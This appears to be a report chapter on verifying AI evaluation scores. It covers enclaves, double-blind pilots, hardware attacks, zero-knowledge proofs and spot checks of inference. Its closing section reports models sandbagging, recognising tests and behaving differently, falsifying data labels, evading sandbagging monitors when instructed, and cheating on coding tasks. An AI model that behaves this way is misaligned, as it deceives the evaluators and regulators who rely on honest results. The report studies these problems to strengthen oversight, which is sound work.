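Christoph Schnabl and three colleagues at the University of Cambridge built the prototype for *Attestable Audits* on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. In their design, an enclave can first compress the model and sign a statement that the compressed version came from the full one. Another enclave then tests the compressed version, returns a single overall score and publishes the signed result in a public log. Finally, users talk to the model in an enclave that checks the model's hash against the log. Each reply comes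 with a signed record linking it to the tested model and its score.

The compression stage helps with a problem from the previous section, where a company tests a 16-bit model and sells an 8-bit one. The signed statement proves that the 8-bit file was made from the 16-bit one, but not that the two perform equally well, and here their performance differed.

The researchers used Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, because Nitro Enclaves can't use GPUs and have limited memory. They compressed it to 4 bits per weight and gave it 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks: MMLU for knowledge, XSum for summarising news articles and ToxicChat for harmful replies. They then repeated the tests without an enclave:

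| Set-up | MMLU score | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compressed model, enclave, 4 processor cores | 51.4% | 1.84 | $5.80 |
| Compressed model, no enclave, 4 cores | 52.6% | 2.04 | $2.61 |
| Compressed model, no enclave, 8 cores | 48.6% | 3.54 | $3.01 |
| 16-bit model, no enclave, GPU | 58.9% | 202 | $0.12 |

Chance could explain the differences between the compressed model's three scores. The 16-bit model did better, partly because the compressed one more often failed to answer in the required format. Leaving out the answers the software couldn't read raises the enclave's score to 57.4%. On ToxicChat, the compressed model in the enclave gave harmful replies to 2.4% of prompts and the 16-bit model to 2.6%, a difference of one reply.

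The paper's figure of 21.7 times the cost of a GPU is for an ordinary processor without an enclave. With the enclave, the cost per token is about 48 times that of the GPU. Very little of this comes from the enclave's own work, which slowed the model by only about 10%. The enclave also needed a larger machine, which roughly doubled the cost of using the processor, and the rest comes from having no GPU.

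For a short test, the delay matters more than the price. Writing 500 replies of 256 tokens, the longest that the researchers allowed on ToxicChat, would take the enclave about 19 hours and cost $7.42. The GPU would take 11 minutes and cost 15 cents. A long agent test would be impractical, because at 1.84 tokens per second, the 100 million tokens that CAISI and UK AISI allow for one attempt on their simulated network would take the enclave almost 21 months.

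Enclaves that include a GPU remove most of this delay. Trask and colleagues cite an NVIDIA figure of less than 5% extra computing but report no measurement of their own. Schambach and colleagues ran a Llama model of the same size on an H200 and measured a throughput overhead of about 35% to 63% when both the GPU and the virtual machine were protected. The overhead tended to shrink as the GPU handled more requests at once.

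These figures are compatible, because the delay comes mainly from encrypting and copying data sent between the processor and the GPU. Calculations inside the GPU run at about normal speed, so the more work it does per transfer, the smaller the slowdown. Even an overhead of 63% would be a minor expense for most tests.

Checking the processor and the GPU took about 1.2 seconds, but the researchers had to skip part of the check. Their machine was a pre-production model that Intel's standard software couldn't verify, and their tools didn't recognise all of the H200's measurements. This doesn't affect their speed results, but a real Verifier could not have skipped those steps.

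### When the code is secret too

In the setup described so far, both sides can read all the software in the enclave and hide only their data. Trask and colleagues illustrate this with two millionaires who want to know who is richer without revealing their bank balances. The millionaires agree on a short program that compares two numbers, check that the enclave is running it, and each send in a balance. But a model's owner may also want to hide the software that runs the model, and an evaluator may want to hide its scoring method. Hidden code could copy the other side's secrets and send them out.

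One approach lets each side hide part of its code. A tool checks that the hidden part uses only approved functions that cannot send data out, such as the arithmetic functions in the open-source library PyTorch. The other side reads the rest and approves it before anything runs. *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* (2026) instead separates the parties' programs inside the enclave. The attestation then includes which data may pass between the programs and which may leave the enclave.

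The result itself can leak secrets. If the enclave releases only a score out of 300, there are 301 possible values, which carry about 8 bits of information. An evaluator can't extract the weights of even a small model 8 bits at a time. Full transcripts can carry much more, so a model owner worried about leaks will prefer to release only the score. But CAISI used transcripts to discover that models had looked up answers and that its own test environments had faults. Releasing only the score therefore protects the weights best but makes it hardest to tell whether an authentic score is also valid. One compromise would be to run a transcript reviewer inside the enclave and release only its counts of suspected cheating and truncated answers.

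An audit may involve several organisations and stages. One company might own the model, a second might write the questions, and a third might run the product. Earlier projects designed a new protocol for every such arrangement. *Cove*, a framework presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, instead provides standard building blocks, each an attested computation, which users can join into a longer workflow. *Cove* describes three uses: serving a model whose capabilities an enclave has tested, running confidential benchmarks, and letting two parties verify capabilities on both sides.

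The code has been released, and the confidential benchmark has been demonstrated from start to finish on Intel hardware. The benchmark runs on dstack, a system for moving protected programs between enclaves from different makers (*Dstack*, 2025). Reusable components could save a great deal of work, since one careful review of a component would serve many audits, but a fault in a popular component would affect every audit that used it.

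### The double-blind pilots

On 27 August 2026, Google DeepMind announced what it called the world's first double-blind evaluations of a proprietary, frontier-class model. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) presents the method mainly as protection against contamination, since Google can't train a model on questions it never receives.

In a 2024 rehearsal, Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute (now UK AISI) used the same basic software, PySyft, to test GPT-2 on five rows of a biology dataset called CAMEL-bio. GPT-2 is an old OpenAI model that anyone can download, and the dataset was also public, so the rehearsal could not show whether two organisations would trust the system with real secrets. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* explains that the rehearsal helped the non-profit,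 which develops PySyft, find out which features the software still needed.

In 2026 they did. The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, whose weights Google has never released. The machine was a virtual machine on Google Cloud with Intel's memory encryption and one NVIDIA H100. Trask and colleagues describe a procedure that runs as follows:

1. The model's owner prepares the weights and the software that runs them, and the evaluator prepares its questions and test code.
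2. One side starts the enclave and pays for it. This gives it the power to switch the enclave off, but no other privilege.
3. Each side asks the enclave for a signed hash of its software and checks it.
4. If their programs have to fit together closely, each side can upload a dummy version of its model or test for the other to practise with.
5. Both sides upload their real files and code, with secret parts of the code blacked out if necessary.
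6. Each side reviews the other's code and approves it.
7. The enclave runs the test and sends the result to whichever side they agreed should receive it.

AVERI, a non-profit that works on outside auditing of AI, ran one of the two pilots using prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons. MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* lists 12,000 public practice prompts and 12,000 private ones for each language. For the pilot, MLCommons provided reserve prompts that no model had ever processed. They covered weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran the other pilot with its own private prompts, meant to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore.

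Getting two organisations to entrust real secrets to a shared machine is an advance on the rehearsal. Trask and colleagues report that computing is no longer the main obstacle. The organisations needed more effort to draw up legal agreements and review each other's code, and the researchers hope standard procedures will eventually make both almost automatic.

The pilots don't show that a company would risk putting its newest and most valuable weights into an enclave, though. Epoch AI's *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (Jun 2025)* lists a June 2025 preview of the model, so it was more than a year old when Google announced the pilots. It was also one of Google's lighter models, as its name suggests.

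The participants also admit to three gaps in the protection. Gemini's software contains proprietary functions that are not in any open-source library, and replacing them would have taken too much engineering. AVERI therefore couldn't inspect these functions, and the approved list couldn't cover them. Google told AVERI about this, and AVERI accepted it, which meant relying on the rest of the enclave to stop any hidden function from copying the questions.

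The operating system builds were not reproducible either. Google publishes the source code and the expected measurements, and outsiders have validated its build process. But each build uses a private signing key, so nobody else can produce an identical file. An outsider can confirm that the enclave runs the system Google published, but must trust Google and those validators that it was built from the public source.

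The most awkward gap is that Google's own services signed and verified the attestation. Trask and colleagues argue that an enclave is trustworthy as long as the cloud company and the chip maker have no reason to conspire against the customer. In the pilots, Google both ran the cloud and owned the model, so AVERI was relying on Google to confirm that Google's machine was running the right software. Nothing suggests that Google misused this position, but a Verifier that distrusted Google would not have accepted this arrangement. An obvious improvement would be for AVERI to check Intel's and NVIDIA's signatures itself.

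The technical report offers little to someone who wants to check a reported result. It gives no scores and describes no comparison between the weights that Google loaded into the enclave and those it serves to the public, so the pilots leave continuity untested. Google could have loaded a more cautious version of Flash-Lite, and the procedure would have run the same way.

AVERI's staff decrypted and judged the model's answers themselves. This gave them the transcripts they needed to spot problems, but any score would therefore depend on their marking as well as on the hardware. The report has thirty authors, all from organisations that took part, and half of them have posts at Google. OpenMined also lists Google among its early funders. The report is more believable because it is open about the gaps, but no independent body has yet published a review of the pilots.

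### Attacks on the hardware

Researchers have broken enclaves repeatedly. *Attestable Audits* cites attacks from 2021, 2024 and 2025. The 2025 attack, BadRAM, makes two memory addresses refer to the same place, which can let an attacker interfere with protected memory from outside. In June 2026, Gloria Z also described attacks in which the attacker places a device on the wires between the processor and its memory. Because the memory encryption follows predictable patterns, the attacker may be able to work out keys from the traffic.

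The damage depends on what the attacker gets. If the attacker can read memory, the weights or the questions may leak, but the score can still be authentic. Stealing the key that signs attestations is worse for a Verifier, because the thief can sign a report with any measurement and any score, even without the chip. For example, a forged report giving Heron a score of 22% would pass every check described above.

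Chipmakers designed enclaves mainly to stop hostile software, and firmware updates can fix many of the faults that such software exploits. A Verifier can then reject reports from chips without the update. Gloria Z compares enclaves with other complicated systems, which become more secure as people find and repair their faults, and doesn't consider the weaknesses fundamental. But some fixes would slow the chips down, and an update can't easily stop someone who has physical access to the machine.

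For ordinary cloud customers, locks and cameras deal with most of the remaining risk, since the likely attacker is a rogue employee. An evaluation is different because the Prover may own the building. If Heron's maker hosts the enclave, the company has the time and motive to attack the hardware, which puts the questions and the score at risk. Having the regulator host it puts the weights at risk instead. For a high-stakes test, a data centre that belongs to neither side, with both sides' seals on the machine, would be a sensible choice because attacks that need physical access would matter much less there.

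### Trusting the chip maker

Even a perfectly built enclave depends on the company that certifies its keys. Intel, AMD or NVIDIA could certify a key that doesn't belong to a real enclave and use it to sign anything. Gloria Z considers this the hardest part of the scheme to accept, especially between countries, where the company that makes one side's chips may be under the other side's jurisdiction.

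Trask and colleagues reply that the chip makers' secret firmware is the same for every customer, so a machine's operator can't use it to target one victim. This is reassuring if the worry is a hidden flaw that a maker puts in all its chips, because many researchers would have a chance to find it, but it doesn't help against a single false certificate.

Some hardware also requires trusting a single company. Amazon both rents out the machines that run Nitro Enclaves and signs the attestations, so it could forge one without another company's help.

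*Attestable Audits* suggests running the same test on hardware from several manufacturers. If the Verifier requires all the results to agree, a forger has to defeat every manufacturer's system, but a thief who wants the weights or the questions has to defeat only one. If each of three systems independently has a 5% chance of being broken, the chance that all three are broken is 1 in 8,000, while the chance that at least one is broken is about 14%. Using several manufacturers would therefore suit a public model and a test that no longer needs to be secret, but Heron's maker would probably refuse. The Verifier would also have to allow for small differences in scores, because different chips round numbers differently.

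In the longer term, hardware makers could publish the designs of the parts that matter for security. Gloria Z points to OpenTitan and Caliptra, two projects that produce open designs for security hardware. Outsiders could then check the designs for faults, although they would still need a way to confirm that the factory had followed them.

### Models that need many machines

Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite ran on a machine with one GPU, but the largest models are too big for that. A trillion-parameter model's weights take up a terabyte at 8 bits each, so storing them alone would require 13 H100s, which have 80 gigabytes of memory each. Trask and colleagues call a protected cluster of many machines their next milestone.

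Each GPU in such a cluster has its own key and produces its own report. The Verifier has to check every report and confirm that all connections between machines are encrypted, because one unprotected machine could leak part of the weights or alter the answers. Encrypting those connections may also slow the model more than Schambach and colleagues found with a single GPU, since the machines exchange data constantly. The checks are easy to automate. Building the cluster and reviewing its software will take longer, but AI companies have commercial reasons to do this work, because some customers want proof that nobody can read their conversations. Gloria Z notes that Apple, WhatsApp and Google already have enclave-based AI services for this purpose.

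Agent tests are harder to attest because the attestation covers only what is inside the protected cluster. If a model is trying to break into a simulated network, its tools and target machines have to be in the cluster too. Trask and colleagues speculate that enclaves could make such tests safer, because if the model tampered with its harness or weights, the hash would stop matching and the machine would halt. To catch changes made in memory during the test, however, the enclave would have to keep re-measuring itself, because the measurements they describe are taken when software loads.

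## Can cryptographic proof or spot checks replace trust in hardware?

A company can avoid relying on a chip maker's signature by proving mathematically that the model it committed to gave the reported answers. Letting a trusted party recompute a random sample of the answers takes less computation, but that party then needs the model's weights.

### What the company proves

Suppose Heron's maker has published h, the hash of Heron's weights. Both sides know the 300 questions and the marking rule, but only the company has the weights, W. It wants to prove this statement:

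*There is a file W with hash h such that running the model with W on the 300 questions gives these 300 answers, and marking them gives a score of 22%.*

A zero-knowledge proof convinces the Verifier that the statement is true and reveals nothing else about W. The Verifier doesn't have to run the model either. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) explains that checking a proof usually takes much less work than repeating the computation. It also notes that people often call any short proof "zero-knowledge", even one that doesn't hide its inputs.

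A proof system writes the whole calculation as a long table of numbers linked by rules, such as one entry being the product of two others. It encodes the table as polynomials, arranged so that a single broken rule changes the result at almost every point, because two different polynomials of degree d can agree at no more than d points. The company commits to its table before a point is chosen at random, then shows that the rules hold at that point. If d is a billion and there are 2¹²⁴ points to choose from, a false table would pass this check less than once in 10²⁸ attempts.

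The random choice can come from a hash of everything the company has committed to so far, so the Verifier needn't be present and anyone can check the proof later. To keep W secret, the company masks the values it reveals with random numbers.

### The first proofs of evaluations

South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, applied this to test results. (A zkSNARK is a zero-knowledge proof that is short and needs no conversation between the two sides.) Their procedure runs as follows:

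1. The company exports its model to a standard file format, and a program called ezkl turns every operation into rules of the kind described above. The program also produces a proving key for the company and a verification key for everyone else.
2. The company runs the model on the test questions in the ordinary way and records the outputs.
3. For each output, it generates a proof with the weights as a secret input. The proof contains the output and the hash of the weights.
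4. It combines the proofs. The easy way is to publish them all in a bundle, which lets anyone calculate the score but also shows every answer. The company can instead generate one more proof, which shows that all the others are valid and reveals only the score.
5. The Verifier checks the proofs with the verification key and confirms that the hash is the same throughout.

South and colleagues measured the cost of proving a single output for several small models:

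| Model | Parameters | Time to prove | Time to verify | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small image classifier | 19,800 | 3.1 s | 0.03 s | 15 KB |
| LSTM (an older type of language model) | 29,000 | 35 s | 0.10 s | 41 KB |
| Image generator | 1,065,000 | 142 s | 0.42 s | 1.9 MB |
| nanoGPT (a tiny modern language model) | 250,000 | 2,781 s | 2.69 s | 0.7 MB |

Proving time depends more on the number of operations than on the number of parameters, so nanoGPT takes much longer than the larger image generator. NanoGPT's proving key is also 219 GB. This scheme requires a proof for every token from a language model, so proving 1,000 nanoGPT answers of 500 tokens each would take about 44 years on one machine, although many machines could share the work.

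The scheme requires some trust. Someone has to generate its public parameters from random numbers, and anyone who kept those numbers could undermine the proofs. South and colleagues use parameters from a public ceremony with many contributors, which is safe as long as at least one of them destroyed their share of the random numbers.

### What proofs cost in 2026

Early estimates for large models were discouraging. zkLLM, a proof system from 2024, took 803 seconds to prove one pass through LLaMA-2-13B, Meta's 13-billion-parameter model. *DiFR* (2025) repeats an estimate that proving 2,000 tokens would take 18 days. That estimate assumes a separate pass for each token, but once an answer exists, the company can run the whole text through the model in one pass and get its choice of next token at every position. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) lists the same 803 seconds as the time for 2,048 tokens.

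Solberg's own system proved 4,096 tokens from Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters, in 92.5 seconds on one GPU, or 22.6 milliseconds per token. Renting the GPU for that long would cost 6.4 cents at a public price. Proving took about 50 times as long as running the model. The proof is 135 MiB, and a single processor core can check it in 19 seconds. Solberg works at a company that develops this technology, and the paper is a preprint, but the code is public, so others can repeat the measurements.

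Solberg also gives figures for FlashProve, a system from Anthropic:

| Proof system | Model | Text per run | Proving time | Hides the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ezkl | nanoGPT | 1 token | 2,781 s | Yes |
| zkLLM | LLaMA-2-13B | 2,048 tokens | 803 s | Yes |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 4,096 tokens | 92.5 s | No |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick (400 billion parameters, of which each token uses 16 billion) | 24 texts of 1,024 tokens | 223 s | Yes |

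By default, FlashProve checks only one token after each text. This is poorly suited to essays but may be enough for a multiple-choice test where the model answers with a single letter. At this speed, 300 such questions would take about 48 minutes on one GPU.

For a test with 1,000 longer answers of 500 tokens each, the proofs would take about 3.1 hours and cost about $8 at Solberg's speed of 22.6 milliseconds per token. This estimate leaves out the questions and assumes that the prover can pack short answers together without losing speed, which Solberg did not measure. If each answer needed its own 4,096-token proof, the proofs would take 26 hours and cost $64. A company about to release a model could afford either.

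Much worse figures still circulate. noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference* repeats a figure of 150 seconds per token for Llama-3 8B on a single processor core. That figure comes from an unreviewed preprint that describes no experimental set-up. At that rate, the same 1,000 answers would take about 2.4 core-years. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) measured 526 seconds for 16 tokens from GPT-2 Large, using 32 processor threads. These systems run on ordinary processors and use different software, so the gap between these figures and the better ones doesn't measure progress over time.

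Some companies claim even faster proofs. In August 2026 a start-up called Attestable announced that it had solved the problem of practical zero-knowledge proofs, and reported proving 53 tokens per second for Gemma 4 31B on one GPU with a 16,000-token text. Solberg's system proves about 41 tokens per second on a similar model and length, so the claim is not outlandish. But noze found that Attestable had not named its proof system or released what outsiders would need to repeat the benchmark. Whether a false proof would fail matters more than speed, and outsiders cannot tell without those details.

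Long tests are still difficult to prove. Solberg proved a text of 16,384 tokens for 28 cents but ran out of memory on one of 32,000. At 22.6 milliseconds per token, proving a 100-million-token attempt on CAISI and UK AISI's simulated network would take 26 days, even with enough memory. The proof would also cover only the model's own calculations, not the tools it used or the computers it attacked. South and colleagues encounter this problem with coding tests, where the grader has to run the program the model wrote. A company that wanted to prove its score while hiding the program would also have to prove that the program ran correctly.

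No one has demonstrated these methods on the very largest models. *AViD Workshop 2026* notes that enclaves are typically impractical for models with several terabytes of weights, and no model in the table is close to that size at the precision the provers used.

### Proof of a slightly different model

These cryptographic proofs apply to exact whole-number arithmetic, but companies normally run their models in floating point, where rounding depends on the order of the calculations. Solberg therefore converts Qwen2.5-32B into an integer version and produces proofs for that version.

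The two versions behave similarly but not identically. On ordinary text, the integer version's top-ranked next token differs from the original's at 13.7% of positions. The integer version scores 81.8% on the MMLU knowledge test, compared with 83.2% for the original, and 88.0% on a test of school mathematics, compared with 88.6%. If Heron's maker proved a score for an integer version and sold the floating-point one, a regulator would have proof of a similar model's score but not of the product's. The company could remove the difference by selling the integer version, if customers accepted the small loss in quality.

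Solberg's proofs also leak information about the weights, and an observer could work out the whole model from about 20,000 of them. The leak doesn't matter for Qwen, which anyone can download, but Heron's maker would need a system that hides the weights, such as FlashProve.

### Recomputing a sample

A party that the company trusts with the weights can do without any of this. It runs the model again on some of the questions and compares the results with the reported answers. If a share f of the answers is false and the checker picks k at random, the chance of catching at least one false answer is:

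1 − (1 − f)^k

If a fraction f of the company's answers are false, k random checks will all miss them with probability of about (1 − f)ᵏ. If 5% of the answers are false, 60 checks catch the company with probability 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%. Sixty checks work about as well for 100,000 answers as for 1,000.

Spot checks also limit how far a company can move its score without much risk of being caught. Suppose Heron really got 90 of the 300 questions right, or 30%. To report 22%, the company has to falsify 24 answers, or 8% of the test, and 60 checks would catch this more than 99% of the time. To lower the score by one percentage point, it has to falsify only three answers, and 60 checks would catch this about half the time. Spot checks are therefore much better at ruling out large lies than small ones, which seldom change a decision.

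The company has to commit to all its answers before it learns which ones the checker will pick. Otherwise it could run the model honestly on those questions and make up the rest. To commit, it can build a Merkle tree by hashing each answer, then hashing the hashes in pairs until one is left, which it publishes. To reveal one of 1,000 answers, the company shows that answer and ten hashes, and the checker can confirm that they produce the published hash.

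For a closed model, the hard part is finding someone to do the checking. A national regulator might qualify if the company trusted the regulator's security. Rival states could do the recomputation in a small cluster that both have secured.

Other designs sample parts of the calculation behind a single answer, so the checker doesn't need the whole model. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the company commits to all the intermediate values and then reveals those along one path through the network. Committing takes about 6 milliseconds and checking about 12, whereas zkLLM needs 388 seconds to prove a run of Llama-2-7B. But the company must also reveal the weights along the path, and one path can easily miss an error elsewhere. Jin and colleagues' method keeps the weights private and needs only a small enclave on an ordinary processor, but the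 customer still has to trust the processor's maker.

### Allowing for rounding

Because of rounding, an honest rerun may not match the original exactly, so comparing ordinary hashes of the outputs would produce false alarms.

In a method called TOPLOC, the company publishes a fingerprint of the activations, the intermediate numbers the model calculates to produce each token. A checker who has the model recalculates the activations and compares them with the fingerprint. Unlike an ordinary hash, the fingerprint changes only slightly when the activations change slightly.

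*DiFR* instead compares the tokens themselves, using the same random seed as the company. The seed is the number that determines the random part of each choice, so if the company reported honestly, a rerun should nearly always pick the same token. When it doesn't, the two candidates should be almost tied. For example, if the checker's copy rates "A" at 8.31 and "B" at 8.30, and the company reported "B", rounding is a reasonable explanation, but it wouldn't be if the copy rated "B" at 5.20.

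The checker has to decide how much difference to tolerate, because even a small rate of false alarms adds up over many checks. If an honest answer fails the comparison 1% of the time, 60 checks of an honest company have a 45% chance of producing at least one false alarm. Missed detections matter less. If the comparison recognises a false answer only 80% of the time, the chance that 60 checks catch a company with 5% false answers falls from 95% to 91%. It therefore makes sense to set a generous tolerance and, after a single failure, to repeat the question on the company's own type of chip before accusing anyone.

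Deterministic inference, in which the same input always gives the same output, would make tolerance unnecessary. Baker and colleagues outline options for controlling variation in outputs. Solberg built software that runs the integer version of Qwen2.5-32B deterministically and compared it with a common 8-bit version. The deterministic version generated answers about as fast as the 8-bit version when handling one request. With 32 requests at once, it generated them at 79% of the speed and took 2.7 times as long to process the prompts. These slowdowns would burden a busy public service but hardly matter for a test.

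Exact repetition would also make it harder for a company to publish only its best run. If the Verifier chooses the seed, a company that repeats the test twenty times with the same settings will get the same score every time. It could still try twenty prompt formats, so the Verifier would have to fix the format too.

### Spot checks inside a proof

*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) combines sampling with zero-knowledge proofs, so no outsider needs the weights and the company can run its normal floating-point model. The company records the calculations as the model answers, commits to the record, and then proves that a random sample of the steps is correct to within rounding. In tests on five models, no honest result exceeded this rounding allowance in 1.85 million blocks of matrix calculations.

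A hash of the company's commitment picks the sample instead of a live Verifier, so the company could keep changing its commitment until the sample contained no false steps. Song allows for 2⁶⁴ attempts and takes 105 samples from each of three groups. If half the steps in a group were false, each attempt would succeed with probability 0.5¹⁰⁵, so 2⁶⁴ attempts would give the company about a one in 2⁴¹ chance of success.

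The default settings are still too loose for an evaluation. As Song acknowledges, a provider could replace just under half the tokens in every response and always pass. These settings can catch a provider that secretly uses a cheaper model for whole responses, because nearly every step would then be wrong. But Heron's maker could change Heron's score by altering one letter at the end of each answer. To verify a score, the proof would have to cover every token that affects it.

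Tightening the tolerated share from half to a tenth raises the number of samples from 315 to 2,073 and multiplies the proving work by about 6.6. A proof for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds of GPU time, even in a mode that uses fewer samples. Song is the sole author of this preprint, so it needs independent review before anyone relies on it.

### What the company can still choose

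A zero-knowledge proof hides the company's weights from the Verifier, but the company still sees the Verifier's questions because it generates the proof on its own machines. If the company commits to Heron's weights before the regulator sends 300 newly written questions, it can't have trained those weights on them. But the questions are no longer secret after that, whereas a double-blind test in an enclave would keep them hidden.

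A valid proof of a model's score on a public benchmark does not show that the questions were new to the model. South and colleagues warn that a developer could train a model to do well on the chosen tests, prove its scores honestly and then serve that same model to everyone. Every check would pass, even if the model were poor at other tasks.

A proved score also doesn't show that customers get the tested model. South and colleagues suggest letting customers challenge any response, which would require the company to prove that weights with the same hash as the tested model's can produce it. They concede that this shows only that the company has such a model, not that it used that model to produce the original response. Frequent, unpredictable challenges would make it risky to substitute a cheaper model, because its responses would often differ from the tested model's.

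Neither a proof nor a recomputation would reveal that the company had hidden other runs or trained Heron to do badly on biology.

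## What if the model was held back, or behaved differently because it was being tested?

Suppose Heron's maker passes every check described so far. The regulator writes 300 new questions about biological weapons, an enclave runs the committed weights on them, the chip signs the result, and the company sells the same weights afterwards. Heron scores 22%, below the experts' average of 40%, but it could still be capable of outscoring them.

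Perhaps nobody tried hard to get good answers out of Heron, or the company built it to do badly on this kind of test. Or Heron may have detected that it was being tested and answered differently, without anyone intending it to.

### Why a low score proves less than a high one

If Heron had scored 60% on questions that nobody outside had seen, the regulator could be fairly sure that Heron has the knowledge. Holding back can't raise a model's score, but the regulator would still have to rule out cheating, which distorted GPT-5.6 Sol's results at METR. Similarly, one working attack on a server proves that a model can carry one out, while a failed attempt may only mean that the prompt was poor or the time limit too short.

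Repeating the test doesn't solve this problem. If a model fails a hacking task 300 times in a row, its success rate is probably below 1%, because a model that succeeded 1% of the time would fail all 300 times only about one time in twenty. But that estimate applies only to the evaluator's set-up. For example, no number of runs at low reasoning effort would have shown how well Astra does on ARC-AGI-3 at maximum effort.

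Suppose the regulator starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that Heron has the dangerous knowledge. Suppose also that a model without the knowledge always scores 22% or lower, while a model with it, performing at full ability, scores that low only one time in a hundred. Heron's score of 22% then cuts the probability that it has the knowledge from 50% to about 1%.

If there is also a 10% chance that a dangerous model would be held back, such a model would score low about 10.9% of the time (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01), so the probability that Heron is dangerous falls only to 0.109/1.109, or about 10%. A much longer test would remove luck from the result, but the probability would stay above 9%. To get it lower, the regulator needs evidence that nobody held Heron back. Combined with the longer test, a check that exposed four out of five held-back models would reduce the probability to about 2%.

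### Too little effort

A company that wants a low score on a dangerous subject can get one without falsifying anything, by making little effort to find better prompts and settings. OpenAI searched for the settings that were lowering GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3, but no company has a commercial reason to search that hard for settings that would raise its model's score on a weapons test.

Outside evaluators have reason to test thoroughly but often lack the time. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days with Astra before the model's release. SecureBio narrowed its assessment and got four. AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators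 often get only 10 to 14 days' notice.

People who want to misuse a model can keep trying for as long as it remains available, and they can share what they learn. A score from a four-day test is therefore best read as a minimum for what the model can do.

### A model built to do badly

Until the scandal broke in 2015, Volkswagen's test-detecting software produced misleading emissions results without anyone tampering with the measurements. Cars on the road ran the same software as cars on the test stand, so comparing hashes would have found no difference. Researchers noticed the problem by measuring exhaust while the cars drove on ordinary roads.

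An inspector with Volkswagen's source code could in principle have found the instructions that lowered emissions during tests. But Heron's weights are billions of numbers, and nobody can read through them to find the part that lowers a virology score.

Van der Weij and colleagues gave an early demonstration of sandbagging in 2024. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) cites it as evidence that language models can adjust their performance to look like less capable systems.

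Taylor and colleagues point out that a developer could also cause sandbagging by accident. Training meant to remove dangerous knowledge may only hide it, and training a model to stop refusing may remove open refusals but leave quiet underperformance. Evaluators who ask for a helpful-only version of Heron therefore can't assume that its results will reflect its full capabilities.

### Models that recognise a test

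Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured it in 12 models. The researchers showed each model 413 transcripts of tests and 333 of real use, and asked questions such as whether the conversation served a practical purpose or measured performance. Because models respond differently to the wording, the researchers chose for each model up to five questions that best brought out its ability.

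The reported measure, AUROC, is the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing would give 0.5. The results ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. At Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest model scored higher than the company's older ones.

These figures depend partly on the choice of transcripts. Every model judged text written by Claude Opus 4.5 to be more like real use than text from other models, so a different mix of transcripts could change the ranking. Li and colleagues also measured what models can recognise when asked, which may be more than they recognise unprompted.

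Evaluators can check a model's written reasoning for unprompted remarks that it is being tested. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that such remarks by Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 20% to 80% over the course of training. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, studied the broader habit of reasoning about how someone will grade or oversee the task, which became more common in o3 and newer OpenAI models during training meant to improve their abilities. Constantin (2026), in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, reports Neo Research's finding that the Chinese models Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro can also recognise tests.

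OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes results from Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. Astra's reasoning mentioned being in a test in 41.1% of Apollo's samples at the second-highest effort setting, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5. At the highest setting, Astra's rate was 50.6%. In one of the tests, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol had done so in 36 of 100. Because Apollo had only three days for its tests and Astra often showed awareness of being tested, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about whether Astra is well behaved.

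Counting how often a model's reasoning mentions being tested gives only a minimum for how often it recognises a test, because it may do so without mentioning it. This limitation is becoming more serious. OpenAI found that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning. When instructed to underperform on tests, Astra could do so without being caught by monitors designed to detect sandbagging. This isn't evidence that it underperforms unprompted.

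### How recognition changes the result

A model that recognises a test may still behave the same, so researchers can check by varying what they tell it about whether it is being watched. *AI models can answer differently when told they are being watched* (Fadelli) describes an experiment in which ten mostly older models had to choose between following a rule and acting on a value such as sympathy. The models followed the rule more often when told that someone might be monitoring their answers. The average gap ranged from about 5 to 50 percentage points across models.

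peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, tried something similar on a programming task with a planted opportunity to cheat. When a line at the start of the prompt said that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 7% of runs, compared with 34% without the line. For Fable 5.1, the rates were 53% and 57%. peralice calls the work very tentative, and it covers a single task. But Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary programming test with exploitable flaws, so a low rate on planted temptations may not carry over to other work.

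To check whether a model behaved differently because it was being tested, Anthropic has an investigator with tools for reading the model's internal state review each audit transcript, and an AI judge scores how far awareness of the test shaped what the model did. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of Claude Mythos 5.2's transcripts reached the level at which awareness influenced a concrete choice, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of whether the influence made Mythos behave better or worse, or by how much. Without that estimate, readers can't correct the published results for the influence.

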